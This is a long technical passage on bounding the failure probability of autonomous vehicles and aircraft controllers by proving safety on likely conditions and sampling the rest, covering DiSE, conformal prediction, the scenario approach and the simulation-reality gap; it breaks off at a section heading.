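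Suppose a region has a probability of 0.01, and 100 more runs would narrow its interval by 0.05. The gain is 0.0005, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per run. If a proof attempt takes as much computation as 400 runs and has a 50% chance of success, its expected gain is 0.005, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ per run, so DiSE tries the proof. If the chance of success were only 10%, DiSE would sample instead. It stops when the total error is small enough or when it has used up its allotted time or number of runs.

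### What the DiSE experiments found

In the first experiment, a program flagged any load of 5,000 or more, which happened with probability 6.68 × 10⁻³. The task was to determine whether this probability was above or below a threshold. DiSE needed about 520 runs, however close the threshold was. When the threshold was within 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the true value, direct sampling was still inconclusive after 200,000 runs. This task is unusually favourable to proof, because a single comparison in the code determines the result and a formula then gives the probability.

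In a second experiment, Ray and Thakkar varied the probability of the rare event. DiSE needed roughly the same number of runs for probabilities between 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻³, while the number direct sampling needed depended on how rare the event was. Above about 10⁻², direct sampling was more efficient because DiSE's proof attempts took extra work. Ray and Thakkar report savings of up to a factor of 100 in tests like this. But the required half-width was 5 × 10⁻³, which is larger than any probability in the 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ range, so the experiment doesn't show that DiSE can measure such small probabilities to within 10%.

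The largest experiment used programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools. Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs and removed those with unsupported features, no variable inputs, runtime errors or excessive running times, which left 126. The programs came without input distributions, so Ray and Thakkar assumed that each input was a whole number from 0 to 99, with small numbers the most common. They compared DiSE with direct sampling and with a purely formal method that divides the inputs as DiSE does but never samples.

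| Method | Median half-width of the interval | Programs with an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 0.0005 | 0 of 126 |
| Proof only | 0.043 | 51 of 126 |
| DiSE | 0.0030 | 59 of 126 |

DiSE clearly improved on the purely formal method, with a narrower interval on 50 programs, an equal one on 71 and a wider one on five. It did better than direct sampling on 64 programs and worse on 62, but its median interval was six times as wide. Ray and Thakkar explain that direct sampling gives narrow intervals when nearly every run has the same result, as happened with many of these programs. However, direct sampling gives a weaker guarantee, because its intervals hold only for a number of runs fixed in advance.

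The direct-sampling median is puzzling, though, because these experiments usually had a budget of 2,000 runs, and the type of interval they used can't have a half-width below about 0.001 with that many runs. Direct sampling may have had a larger budget in this comparison.

These are small integer programs. For a program with one input between 0 and 99, an engineer could get the exact answer by running all 100 possible inputs. The other test programs were textbook routines and four short pieces of production code, including a checksum and part of a database. The calculation for a target of 10⁻⁹ comes from the formulas, not from an experiment. DiSE shows that the accounting works and that software can choose between proof and sampling automatically, but it doesn't show that anyone can make w small for a driverless car.

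### Whether the residual region stays small

The braking system has one uncertain input, so the likely conditions lie close to zero and a proof can easily cover them. With many inputs, a proof of the region around zero may cover almost nothing. If a run has d independent inputs, each following N(0,1), most runs lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √(d − 1) from the origin, as *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* explains. The formulas in that paper give the residual mass for a proof that covers every run within a distance of 4:

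| Uncertain inputs | Residual mass w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00006 |
| 2 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.72 |
| 100 | almost 1 |

With 100 inputs, the proof would have to cover every run within a distance of 12.2 to bring w down to 0.001. That includes runs in which one input is 12 standard deviations from its mean, and most systems would fail on such a run.

A differently shaped region can avoid this problem. A box that limits each of the 100 inputs to 4.42 standard deviations also leaves w = 0.001. Many reachability proofs have this form, because they allow any disturbance up to a fixed limit at every step. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the car stays in its lane if the wind never moves it by more than 0.08 m in one step. Suppose these movements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.016 m, so the limit is five standard deviations. A one-minute run has 600 random inputs,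 but the chance that any of them exceeds the limit is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴.

This works because the lane-keeping controller is simple and corrects every disturbance. A box also includes runs in which every input is near its limit at once. These runs almost never happen, but a more delicate system might fail in some of them. So w can still be small in high dimension, but it then depends heavily on how well the system withstands sustained disturbances and how tightly the prover can bound their effects.

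A second objection is that proofs may cover only conditions that nobody worried about. Even then, a proof saves simulation time, because direct sampling spends most of its runs on those conditions. It also rules out unexpected failures under those conditions. In the earlier example, a software fault causes a crash when the sensor error is between 3.0 and 3.1. An engineer who assumed that moderate errors were safe would have missed the fault, but a prover run on the range up to 3.9 should find it.

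But proving the easy conditions may leave too many runs to simulate. For a target of 10⁻⁹, a proof that covers 90% of conditions reduces the number of clean runs required from three billion to 300 million, which is still impractical for a detailed driving simulator. Reducing it to 300,000 would require a proof that covers 99.99% of conditions, including many unusual ones.

The third objection is that w depends on the nominal distribution, even though the proof doesn't. If the braking sensor's standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1, the proof for errors between −3.5 and 3.9 remains valid, but w rises from 2.81 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.35 × 10⁻³. The true failure probability rises by a factor of about nine, so an engineer who used the old value of w would understate the risk. Ray and Thakkar assume that the input distribution is exactly right and leave uncertain distributions to future work.

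Direct sampling in a simulator has the same weakness, but the split makes it easier to check. The engineer can measure w without running the braking system, by comparing the sensor with a more accurate one on ordinary drives and counting how often the error leaves the verified range. In ten million independent measurements, she would expect about 2,800 such errors, enough to estimate w to within about 2%. The proof then guarantees that p is no greater than w, even if she knows nothing about how the errors are distributed outside the range. To get a tighter bound on p from simulations, she still has to model the residual region realistically.

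### Evidence from control systems

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* analysed the ACAS Xu neural networks in encounters where another aircraft starts on a circle around the aircraft carrying the system. The speeds were fixed, and only the other aircraft's starting position and heading varied. The researchers divided these starting conditions into 198,764 cells and calculated an over-approximation of the aircraft's motion from each one. If they couldn't prove a cell safe, they split it into eight smaller cells and tried again, up to two times.

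After about 12 days, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting conditions. If all starting conditions are equally likely, w is 0.097. Coverage was only about 75% when the other aircraft approached from ahead on the left or right, and between 85% and 100% when it approached from other directions. If real encounters came mostly from ahead on the left or right, w would be closer to 0.25.

Whether this proof is worth the effort depends on the target. For p below 10⁻⁴, it reduces the number of clean runs needed from 30,000 to about 2,900, which hardly justifies 12 days of computing. If the analysis used all 24 processor cores of the researchers' machine throughout, and one simulated encounter takes one second on one core, the proof saves time only for targets below about 10⁻⁷.

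The study covered only the formal half, so it didn't sample the remaining 9.7% or estimate a failure probability. It suggested searching the unproved conditions for collisions, and monitoring flights so that a more robust controller takes over whenever an encounter starts in one of those conditions. Such a monitor would use the proof to reduce r as well as w's effect on testing, since the system would behave more safely in the conditions the proof doesn't cover.

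The bounds that Boetius and colleagues computed for one ACAS Xu network with five varying inputs show the same trade-off. Direct sampling would need about 67,000 evaluations of the network for a 10% relative error. Sampling only the inputs that the proof left undecided would need about 2,100 evaluations after ten seconds of proof and about 44 after an hour. But a computer can evaluate such a small network 67,000 times in about a second, so neither proof would save time. Combining the methods makes sense when each run is slow, as with a full vehicle simulation, or when failures are much rarer.

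Sampling can also guide the proof itself. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then divide the input space along it. They prove some pieces safe and others unsafe, starting with the most probable, and so obtain guaranteed bounds on the probability of safe behaviour. They tested the method on networks including ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller. The samples only suggest where to divide the space, so a misleading sample can slow the proof but can't make its result wrong.

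Other work on control uses the two methods separately. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes a formal check for learned controllers and a check with random trajectories, which also works when the system has too many dimensions for the formal check.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* samples inside a set that a simplified model had classified as safe, which is nearly the reverse of proving the common cases and sampling the rest. In its cruise-control test, about one run in 120 from inside the set ended in a collision. An engineer who trusted the model and sampled only outside the set would have missed all of these collisions. About 350 runs inside the set would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one, so it is worth sampling some conditions that a proof supposedly covers. Such a check can expose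 a badly wrong model, but confirming a target of 10⁻⁹ this way would again take three billion runs.

None of these control studies carries out the whole procedure of constructing a proof on one region, sampling the rest, and deriving a single bound on p.

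## Measuring the learned components and proving the rest

An engineer can also divide the system instead of the conditions it meets. She measures the parts she can't describe mathematically, such as a camera and the neural network that interprets its images. She then proves that the whole system is safe as long as those parts are accurate enough.

The earlier lane-keeping example shows how the two halves fit together. The original proof assumed that the car knows its distance e from the centre of the lane. Suppose a camera and a neural network now estimate that distance with an error v, and the car corrects a tenth of the estimate at each step:

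next e = e − 0.1(e + v) + d.

As before, the wind d is at most 0.02 m per step and the car starts within 0.3 m of the centre. If the camera's error is never larger than η, the car stays within 0.2 + η metres or 0.3 m of the centre, whichever is larger. It leaves the lane at 0.8 m, so the proof succeeds for any η below 0.6 m. The engineer has to measure η rather than derive it from a model, because nobody can describe mathematically every image the camera might produce.

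### Generating the camera's images

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to include the camera in the proof. It examined a simulated aircraft that taxies along a runway at 5 m/s, steered by a neural network that uses images from a camera on the right wing. A prover requires a precise set of inputs, and the researchers had no way to write down which combinations of pixels look like a runway. They therefore trained a second network, called a generator, on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The generator produces a plausible image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two extra numbers that account for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

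Connecting the generator to the controller gave a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The researchers divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the range of steering commands possible in each, and over-approximated where the aircraft could go next. The analysis guaranteed that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees would reach a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. It was inconclusive about whether the aircraft would always remain on the runway in some cases where it started near the edge, pointing outwards.

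These guarantees cover only the images that the generator can produce. To see how much this left out, Katz and colleagues found the generated image closest to each training image. The worst mismatch was a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line. But all the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, so this check couldn't reveal problems in other weather or at other times of day. The generator also produced faulty images at the extremes of its two extra inputs, and the researchers excluded those extremes from the proof.

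*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the study also reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 × 16, and replaced the original image generator with a simpler network that imitated it. The methods in the rest of this section leave the images out of the proof and describe only how wrong the perception network's estimates can be.

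### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of measured errors into a bound on the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the procedure. The engineer collects K errors, called the calibration data, and sorts them from smallest to largest. She chooses the probability δ with which the next error may exceed the bound, and calculates

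p′ = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The bound C is the p′-th smallest error, and it satisfies

P(next error ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ.

This works because, if all K + 1 errors come independently from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the order. It therefore falls in the first p′ places with probability p′/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. The argument requires no knowledge of the network or of the shape of the distribution.

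Suppose the engineer makes 99 drives of 100 steps each and records the largest camera error in each drive. For δ = 0.05, she needs the 95th smallest of these values, which is 0.25 m. On the next drive, the camera's error stays within 0.25 m throughout with at least 95% probability. The proof then shows that the car stays within 0.45 m of the centre with at least the same probability.

If δ is too small for the amount of data, p′ is larger than K and there is no finite bound. To avoid this, she needs

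K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

A 95% bound requires 19 drives, a 99% bound requires 99, and a bound that fails once in a million drives requires almost a million.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets she might have collected. With 99 drives, the share of future drives within her particular bound has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points around 95%, which falls to 0.7 points with 999 drives. If she wants the bound to cover 95% of future drives with confidence 1 − β, she can add √(ln(1/β)/(2K)) to the 1 − δ in the formula. With 999 drives and β = 0.05, she would use roughly the 98.9% point of the sorted errors instead of the 95% point.

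The result is a weak bound on the failure probability p. The proof rules out failure on at least 95% of drives, so p is at most 0.05. If none of the 99 drives left the lane, the formula for a clean record already gives a 95% confidence bound of about 0.03. The proof also explains why the car stays in its lane, and it covers every combination of permitted wind and starting position as long as the camera's error stays within its bound.

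The engineer can get a better bound on p by starting from the proof. The proof holds for camera errors up to 0.6 m, so she can count the drives with a larger error. But to claim with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, she would still need three million drives without such an error, the same number as with direct sampling.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach applies when an engineer uses sampled conditions to choose several quantities at once, such as the sides of a box that should contain the errors. She picks the best values that satisfy every sample, and the theory limits how often a new condition will violate them. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, give the rule

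N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

where N is the number of samples and d the number of quantities chosen. With confidence 1 − β, a new condition then violates the choice with a probability of at most ε. The rule requires the constraints to be convex in the chosen quantities, which means that any mixture of two acceptable choices is also acceptable.

In the simplest case, we choose one number, the smallest bound that contains all the sampled errors, so d = 1. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the formula gives 20 × (6.91 + 1), or about 158 samples. This is more than necessary, because the formula for a clean record shows that 66 are enough. However, the rule also covers problems with more quantities to choose. For ten quantities, it requires about 340 samples.

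### From one step to a whole drive

Both methods can produce a bound for a single step, but a proof about a drive needs the camera's error to stay within bounds at every step. Suppose the engineer has a 99% bound for each of 100 steps. The union bound says that the probability of at least one violation is no more than the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps:

P(at least one violation) ≤ 100 × 0.01 = 1.

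The guarantee for the whole drive is therefore a probability of at least 0, which is no guarantee at all.

The probability that all 100 bounds hold on a drive depends on how the errors are related. If the errors are independent, all the bounds hold on 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of drives. If violations always happen together, all the bounds hold on 99% of drives. If every drive has exactly one violation, equally likely to occur at any of the 100 steps, each bound still holds on 99% of drives, but no drive satisfies all of them.

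To get 95% for the whole drive from the union bound, she would need a 99.95% bound at each step. This takes at least 1,999 calibration drives, and with exactly 1,999, each bound is the largest error seen at that step. The proof then has to allow for all these largest errors occurring in the same drive.

The calibration in the previous example avoided this by using the largest error from each whole drive. Each drive then counts as one data point, regardless of how many steps it has or how its errors are related, and 19 drives are enough for a 95% bound.

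The disadvantage is that a single difficult moment sets the bound for the whole drive. Suppose the camera is accurate to 0.1 m, except under a bridge, where it can be wrong by 1 m. The bound is then 1 m everywhere, which exceeds the 0.6 m error that the proof tolerates. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) gives each time step its own weight, so the bound can be loose at some times and tight at others. This helps if every car reaches the bridge at the same time step, but less if they arrive at different ones.

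A bound that depends on the car's position handles the bridge better. If the car spends five steps under the bridge, its distance from the centre can grow from 0.3 m to at most 0.67 m, so the car stays in its lane and recovers once the camera is accurate again.

### Different error bounds in different places

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, turned this idea into a general method in December 2025. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), had tested it on a single system. The method has five steps:

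1. Record many runs, with both the true state and the network's estimate at every step.
2. Use some of the runs to divide the state space into box-shaped regions, and share the total allowance δ among them. For a 95% guarantee with seven regions, each could get 0.05/7, or about 0.7%.
3. Use the remaining runs to find an error bound for each region. For each run, take the largest error made inside the region, then apply conformal prediction to these values.
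4. Replace the sensor and the network with an inflated measurement, meaning the true value plus or minus the bound for the current region. Then use a reachability tool to compute the reachable sets.
5. When the calculation splits into too many branches, merge similar ones.

The second step uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best divisions found so far. It favours tight bounds in regions that the system visits often or enters early, because early errors have more time to grow. The third step needs separate runs, because errors measured on the data used to fit the division would look smaller than they are.

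The union bound now adds up the allowed failure probabilities for a few regions instead of for every time step. Splitting a total of 5% equally among seven regions requires at least 139 calibration runs, however long each run is. With a probability of at least 95%, every error stays within the bound for its region, so the true state stays inside the calculated sets for the whole run.

The fifth step is necessary because a reachable set can extend into two regions with different error bounds, or include states in which the controller would take different actions. The tool has to follow each possibility separately, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. Geng and colleagues group branches whose centres are close together and enclose each group in one larger set, which keeps the proof valid but makes it less precise.

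They tested the method on two systems, with 4,000 runs of each. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The other system is a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. The table compares the best results with those of the time-weighted method, all for a 95% guarantee.

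| | Mountain Car, by region | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Guaranteed distance from the walls | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Hours of computing | 256 | 48 | 213 | 196 |

For Mountain Car, the sets were 21% smaller but took five times as long to compute. With only two or three regions, they were larger than those of the best time-weighted version. For the racing car, the improvement was about one centimetre, and merging branches made a bigger difference. With at most 100 branches per step, the tool proved the same distance from the walls as with 500, in 109 hours instead of 336. With at most 25, it took 49 hours but could guarantee a distance of only 9 cm.

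These proofs cover at least 95% of runs, so the car could still hit the wall in up to 5% of runs, which is far above any target failure rate for road vehicles.

### Estimating how often the network is wrong

Another approach estimates how often each error occurs and puts those rates in a probabilistic model. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. They divided both quantities into a few ranges and, for each true range, counted how often the network reported each possible range. They combined these frequencies with the controller and the aircraft's motion in a Markov chain, the kind of model used in the earlier backup-sensor example. A model checker then calculated the probability that the aircraft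 would stray too far from the centreline.

The network's range for the heading was correct in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The researchers therefore built a separate model for each kind of lighting and combined them. For each starting state, their method stores the probability of failure during a 20-step segment and the probabilities of the possible end states.

For example, suppose a centred aircraft fails in a bright segment with probability 0.001 and ends it off-centre with probability 0.05. In the dark segment that follows, it fails with probability 0.1 if it starts centred and 0.5 if it starts off-centre. The total failure probability is

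0.001 + 0.949 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.121.

In the TaxiNet model, an aircraft that was probably centred at the start failed with a probability of up to 3% over two bright segments and 55% over two dark ones. A model built from all the images together gave 31%, which hid the difference. In a simplified model of a racing car, four left turns had a failure probability of up to 34%, compared with 7% for four right turns. Analysing the TaxiNet segments took about 80 seconds and only had to be done once, while building a single model of 64 bright segments took 482 seconds.

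Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for segments in an unknown order. Suppose every type of segment fails with probability at most ε from any permitted distribution of starting states, and the runs that survive again have a permitted distribution. Then k segments in any order fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 0.01, the error probability over ten segments is at most 9.6%. The real cases gave much higher bounds. For TaxiNet, the rule held with ε = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark, so the bound is 84% for just five segments. For a racing track with only right turns and straights, the bound for four segments is 43%, while the direct calculation for four right turns gave 7% to 21%, depending on the start. The researchers advise caution about the high error probabilities because their models are so simplified.

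A more basic problem is that the model draws each estimate independently, given the true state and the lighting. Suppose 1% of estimates are wrong and three wrong ones in a row cause a failure. The probability that any three consecutive estimates are all wrong is one in a million if the errors are independent, but it could be close to one in a hundred if they come from glare that lasts for many images. Calibrating on whole drives avoids this problem because it keeps related errors together.

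The measured frequencies are uncertain too. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) replaces each estimated detection probability with a confidence interval and uses the union bound over the states. With 50 states, each interval must have 99.9% confidence to give 95% confidence that all of them hold. The model checker can then use the least favourable values within the intervals.

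Engineers can apply the same idea to a whole vehicle instead of one network. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse vehicle's situation by whether it is passing through a door and whether an obstacle, a person or another vehicle is nearby, which gives 16 situations. Tests in simulation or on the real vehicle supply the probabilities of moving between situations or failing. In the paper's example, a vehicle with nothing nearby has a 1% chance of failing at the next step, and one with another vehicle nearby has a 7.6% chance. The model checker calculated that the chance of failing in fewer than ten steps was 20% from the first situation and 44% from the second.

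This was a preliminary case study, and the ranking of situations is more useful than the percentages. Proma and colleagues also assumed that four of the 16 situations, those with an obstacle in a doorway, never came up in testing. The method leaves such situations out of the model, which gives them a probability of zero. They acknowledge that this can omit rare but dangerous cases. If 1,000 observed steps from one situation never led to an obstacle in a doorway, the probability of that transition could still be as high as about 0.3%.

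### Checking a learned safe set before and during use

A neural network can also learn which states are safe. Smith and colleagues studied a simulated race in which a drone has to overtake an opponent and pass through a gate. The positions and speeds of the two drones form a 12-dimensional state, too large for an exact reachability calculation. One network controls the drone, and another gives each state a score that should be positive if the drone can overtake safely from there. The second network can be wrong, so Smith and colleagues checked its scores statistically in two stages.

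The global check runs before the race. It simulates 158 pairs of flights from nearby starting states and records how far apart the two flights in each pair become. It then lowers the scores enough to allow for the largest difference and certifies the states whose scores are still not negative. The check is fast but excludes many safe states.

The local check runs during the race when the drone is outside the certified set. It takes a ball around the nearest point on the edge of that set and simulates 158 flights from random states inside the ball. If any flight fails, the check shrinks the ball to exclude that starting state and repeats the test with new samples. If the drone is inside a ball that passes, the learned controller keeps control. Otherwise, a slower controller based on a model of the drone tries to steer it back to a certified state.

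In tests from 500 starting states, the complete system succeeded more often than any alternative, including the learned controller alone. But its calculations took an average of 126 milliseconds per step, and the drone needed a new command every 100 milliseconds. The researchers suggest calculating the global certificate fully in advance if there is enough memory.

The certificate allows up to 10% of sampled states to be wrongly certified, and the proof of the global check seems to have a gap. The 158 samples are enough to bound the difference between flights at one time step, but the certificate relies on bounds for all 30 steps of a simulated flight. Choosing 30 bounds together makes d = 30, and the formula then requires about 740 samples. With 158 samples, the formula supports only ε = 0.47. The local check doesn't have this problem because it counts a whole flight as one success or failure.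 If a tenth of the states in a ball led to failure, the probability of 158 successful flights in a row would be only 6 in 100 million.

Smith and colleagues also say that both guarantees apply to states sampled the way the checks sample them. During a race, however, the controller and the opponent determine which states occur, and these may cluster in the part of the certified set where the network is wrong.

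### When conditions no longer match the calibration data

All the measured bounds depend on future data resembling the calibration data. An engineer who calibrates the lane-keeping camera on dry roads has no guarantee for snow, and checking the proof will not reveal this gap, because the proof assumes the error bound. Even a change to the controller can invalidate the bound, since the car may then visit positions where the camera is less accurate.

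The Mountain Car experiment included blurred images that the network had not seen in training, but the calibration and test runs had the same blur. The experiment therefore shows that conformal prediction can measure how badly a network performs in conditions it wasn't trained on. It doesn't test what happens when conditions change after calibration.

Lindemann and colleagues describe three extensions for such changes. One of them, weighted conformal prediction, applies when the mix of conditions changes in a known way but the errors within each condition stay the same. It uses the same kind of weights as importance sampling. If 10% of the calibration drives were in rain but 50% of future drives will be, each rainy drive gets a weight of 5 and each dry one a weight of 0.56. Weighting can't account for snow if none of the calibration drives had any.

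Robust conformal prediction requires only a limit on how different the new conditions can be. Suppose the change can alter the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points. A bound that covers 98% of drives under the old conditions then covers at least 95% under the new ones, so the engineer can use the 98% bound. If the change could be 5 points or more, no finite bound gives a 95% guarantee. For a guarantee of at most one failure in a million, a change of one in a million is too much. The engineer also has to justify the limit, and she can't do that from the calibration data alone.

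Adaptive conformal prediction requires no assumption about how the data change. It widens the bound after each violation and narrows it slightly whenever the bound holds, so that the long-run share of violations approaches δ. This suits a monitor that runs during driving, but is less useful for a proof completed beforehand, because the error bound can later grow beyond the 0.6 m allowed in the proof. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so a series of violations can still occur just after conditions change, when the car is most likely to leave its lane.

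## What can make both kinds of result wrong

Estimates from simulation and formal proofs can both be wrong about the real system, because they are derived from a simulator or a mathematical model that may not match it. For example, a bound on camera error calibrated on dry roads may not hold in snow. If the simulator and the model share a mistake, combining the two methods doesn't remove it.

Suppose the braking engineer measured the brakes when they were new and used the figures in both the prover's model and the simulator. In both, the car hits the car ahead only if the sensor error is 4 or more. The brakes have since worn, and the real car hits the car ahead at errors of 3.3 or more. She proves that errors between −3.5 and 3.9 are safe, simulates the rest, and again gets p = 1.91 × 10⁻⁴. The true failure probability is now 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, which exceeds even the residual mass of 2.81 × 10⁻⁴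 that the proof was supposed to guarantee as an upper limit.

Real test runs in the residual region would hardly reveal the problem, because about 74% of them would fail instead of the predicted 68%. Most of the extra crashes happen at errors between 3.3 and 3.9, where she has stopped testing because of the proof.

### Three errors between the measured and the real rate

He and colleagues separate the ways in which a measured failure rate can differ from the real one. Let R(system, environment) be the probability of a failure outside the verified region. The engineer wants R(real, real), but her simulator has R(simulated, simulated). The difference between them has two parts:

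- the system error, R(real, simulated) − R(simulated, simulated), which is the effect of putting the real system into the simulated environment;
- the environment error, R(real, real) − R(real, simulated), which is the effect of then replacing the simulated environment with the real one.

She doesn't know R(simulated, simulated) exactly either, because she estimates it from a limited number of runs. The difference between the estimate and the exact value is the sampling error. The differences add up to the whole gap, and none is larger than its absolute value, so

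real failure probability ≤ measured rate + |sampling error| + |system error| + |environment error|.

She calculates the measured rate by multiplying the share of failing runs by the residual mass. The inequality holds for any system, because the proof only adds and subtracts the same quantities. However, the inequality doesn't give the size of the last two errors.

He and colleagues also show that verifying a region reduces only the sampling error. The other two errors stay the same, because conditions in which the system can't fail contributed nothing to them. The sum also assumes that the proof holds for the real system. If it doesn't, as in the example with worn brakes, the sum would need a fourth term for the failures inside the verified region.

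Suppose a simulated car fails once in ten million runs. On real roads, one run in 10,000 takes place on black ice, where the car crashes one time in ten, but the simulator has no ice. The environment error is then 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. A billion direct runs reduce the sampling error to about 10⁻⁸. If the system error is zero, the bound is

10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.011 × 10⁻⁵.

With a hundred billion runs, the sampling error falls to 10⁻⁹ and the bound to 1.0101 × 10⁻⁵, an improvement of less than 0.1%. Three million runs without a failure would have given nearly the same bound, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The engineer would do better to add ice to the simulator. This would move the crashes on ice from the environment error to the measured rate, where she can study them, though it wouldn't make the car safer.

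### Testing the same car on a track and in a simulator

An engineer can measure the system error by running the same tests with the real vehicle and in the simulator, then comparing the outcomes. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports such a comparison between a small car on indoor tracks and a detailed simulation of the same car and tracks.

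They tested two driving systems, a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands and a modular system with separate software for detecting obstacles by laser, planning a path and following it. They also tried two intermediate set-ups, both with the real car moving. In the first, all the sensor data came from the simulator. In the second, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data.

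The table gives the number of failed runs, meaning runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| Driving system and course | Real | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, same course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |
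| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed every failure of the modular system near the bend, and it reported five failures of the neural network that didn't happen in reality. The evidence for the second error is stronger. If the real and simulated failure rates were equal, all four of the modular system's failures would fall among the real runs about 4% of the time, while all five of the neural network's would fall among the simulated runs only 0.4% of the time. Mixed reality matched the real counts on every course, though a handful of runs with a toy-sized car is limited evidence about full-sized ones.

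The researchers also traced the modular system's failures to obstacle detection. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both on the real track and in simulation. The simulated car's left turns had a radius 45% too small and its braking distance was 12% too short, but neither error made the car fail in these runs. The size of a physical error is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the failure rate.

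Most studies of this gap don't measure failures. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. Of these, 132 compared simulated results directly with real ones, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, while 107 compared sensor data or what the software perceived. Such comparisons can help improve a simulator, but they can't provide the system error in the theorem unless someone also works out how a difference in the images changes the number of crashes.

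A claim about rare failures also requires many paired tests. The system error can't exceed the share of tests in which the real and simulated outcomes disagree. If 300 pairs drawn from the nominal distribution all agree, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that this share is below 1%. To show in the same way that the system error is below 10⁻⁵, she would need 300,000 agreeing pairs, which is impractical on a track.

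If a proof holds for the real car, outcomes can disagree only in the residual region, and the limit becomes 3w/n for n pairs drawn from that region. With a residual mass of w = 10⁻³, 300 pairs are enough to bring the limit down to 10⁻⁵. Verifying a region can therefore make the system error much easier to measure, though it doesn't reduce the error. The engineer still has to reproduce the residual conditions on a track in their natural proportions, and those conditions are likely to be unusual and dangerous.

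### Comparing the simulated environment with the real one

For the environment error, He and colleagues suggest estimating a density ratio, the probability density of a scenario in reality divided by its density in the simulator. The engineer usually can't write down either density but can estimate their ratio from examples. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell recorded drives from simulated ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a drive a 75% chance of being real, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

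She can then use the ratio as a weight, as in importance sampling. Suppose heavy rain occurs in 1% of simulated drives but 3% of recorded ones. Rainy drives get a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 0.98. If the car crashes on one in 10,000 rainy drives and one in a million other drives, the simulated crash rate is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ and the corrected rate is 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. The environment error is the difference, about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

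Weighting can't correct for black ice if the simulator never produces any, just as it can't correct for snow missing from the calibration data. Recorded data may not reveal the omission either, so the estimate is least reliable for the rare conditions that matter most. If ice occurs on one drive in 10,000, for example, a set of 10,000 recorded drives has a 37% chance of including none.

Monitoring vehicles in service provides more data and can detect changes. Engineers can count violations of the assumptions behind a proof or simulation instead of waiting for crashes. Suppose a proof assumes that the brakes always achieve a certain deceleration, and a fleet makes 100,000 hard stops a month. If one stop in 10,000 falls short, engineers will find about ten cases a month in the logs, perhaps long before one of them leads to a collision. But this evidence arrives only after people have started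 to depend on the vehicles, and it covers only the assumptions that someone thought to monitor.

He and colleagues would use new data from operation to update the environment model. They think this need not happen often, because most features of the environment change slowly. A software update is harder to handle, because it can change the system error immediately. They would repeat the safety proof after every software update, using methods such as importance sampling to save time. They know of no effective solution already in practical use.

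### Adding doubt about a proof to the estimate

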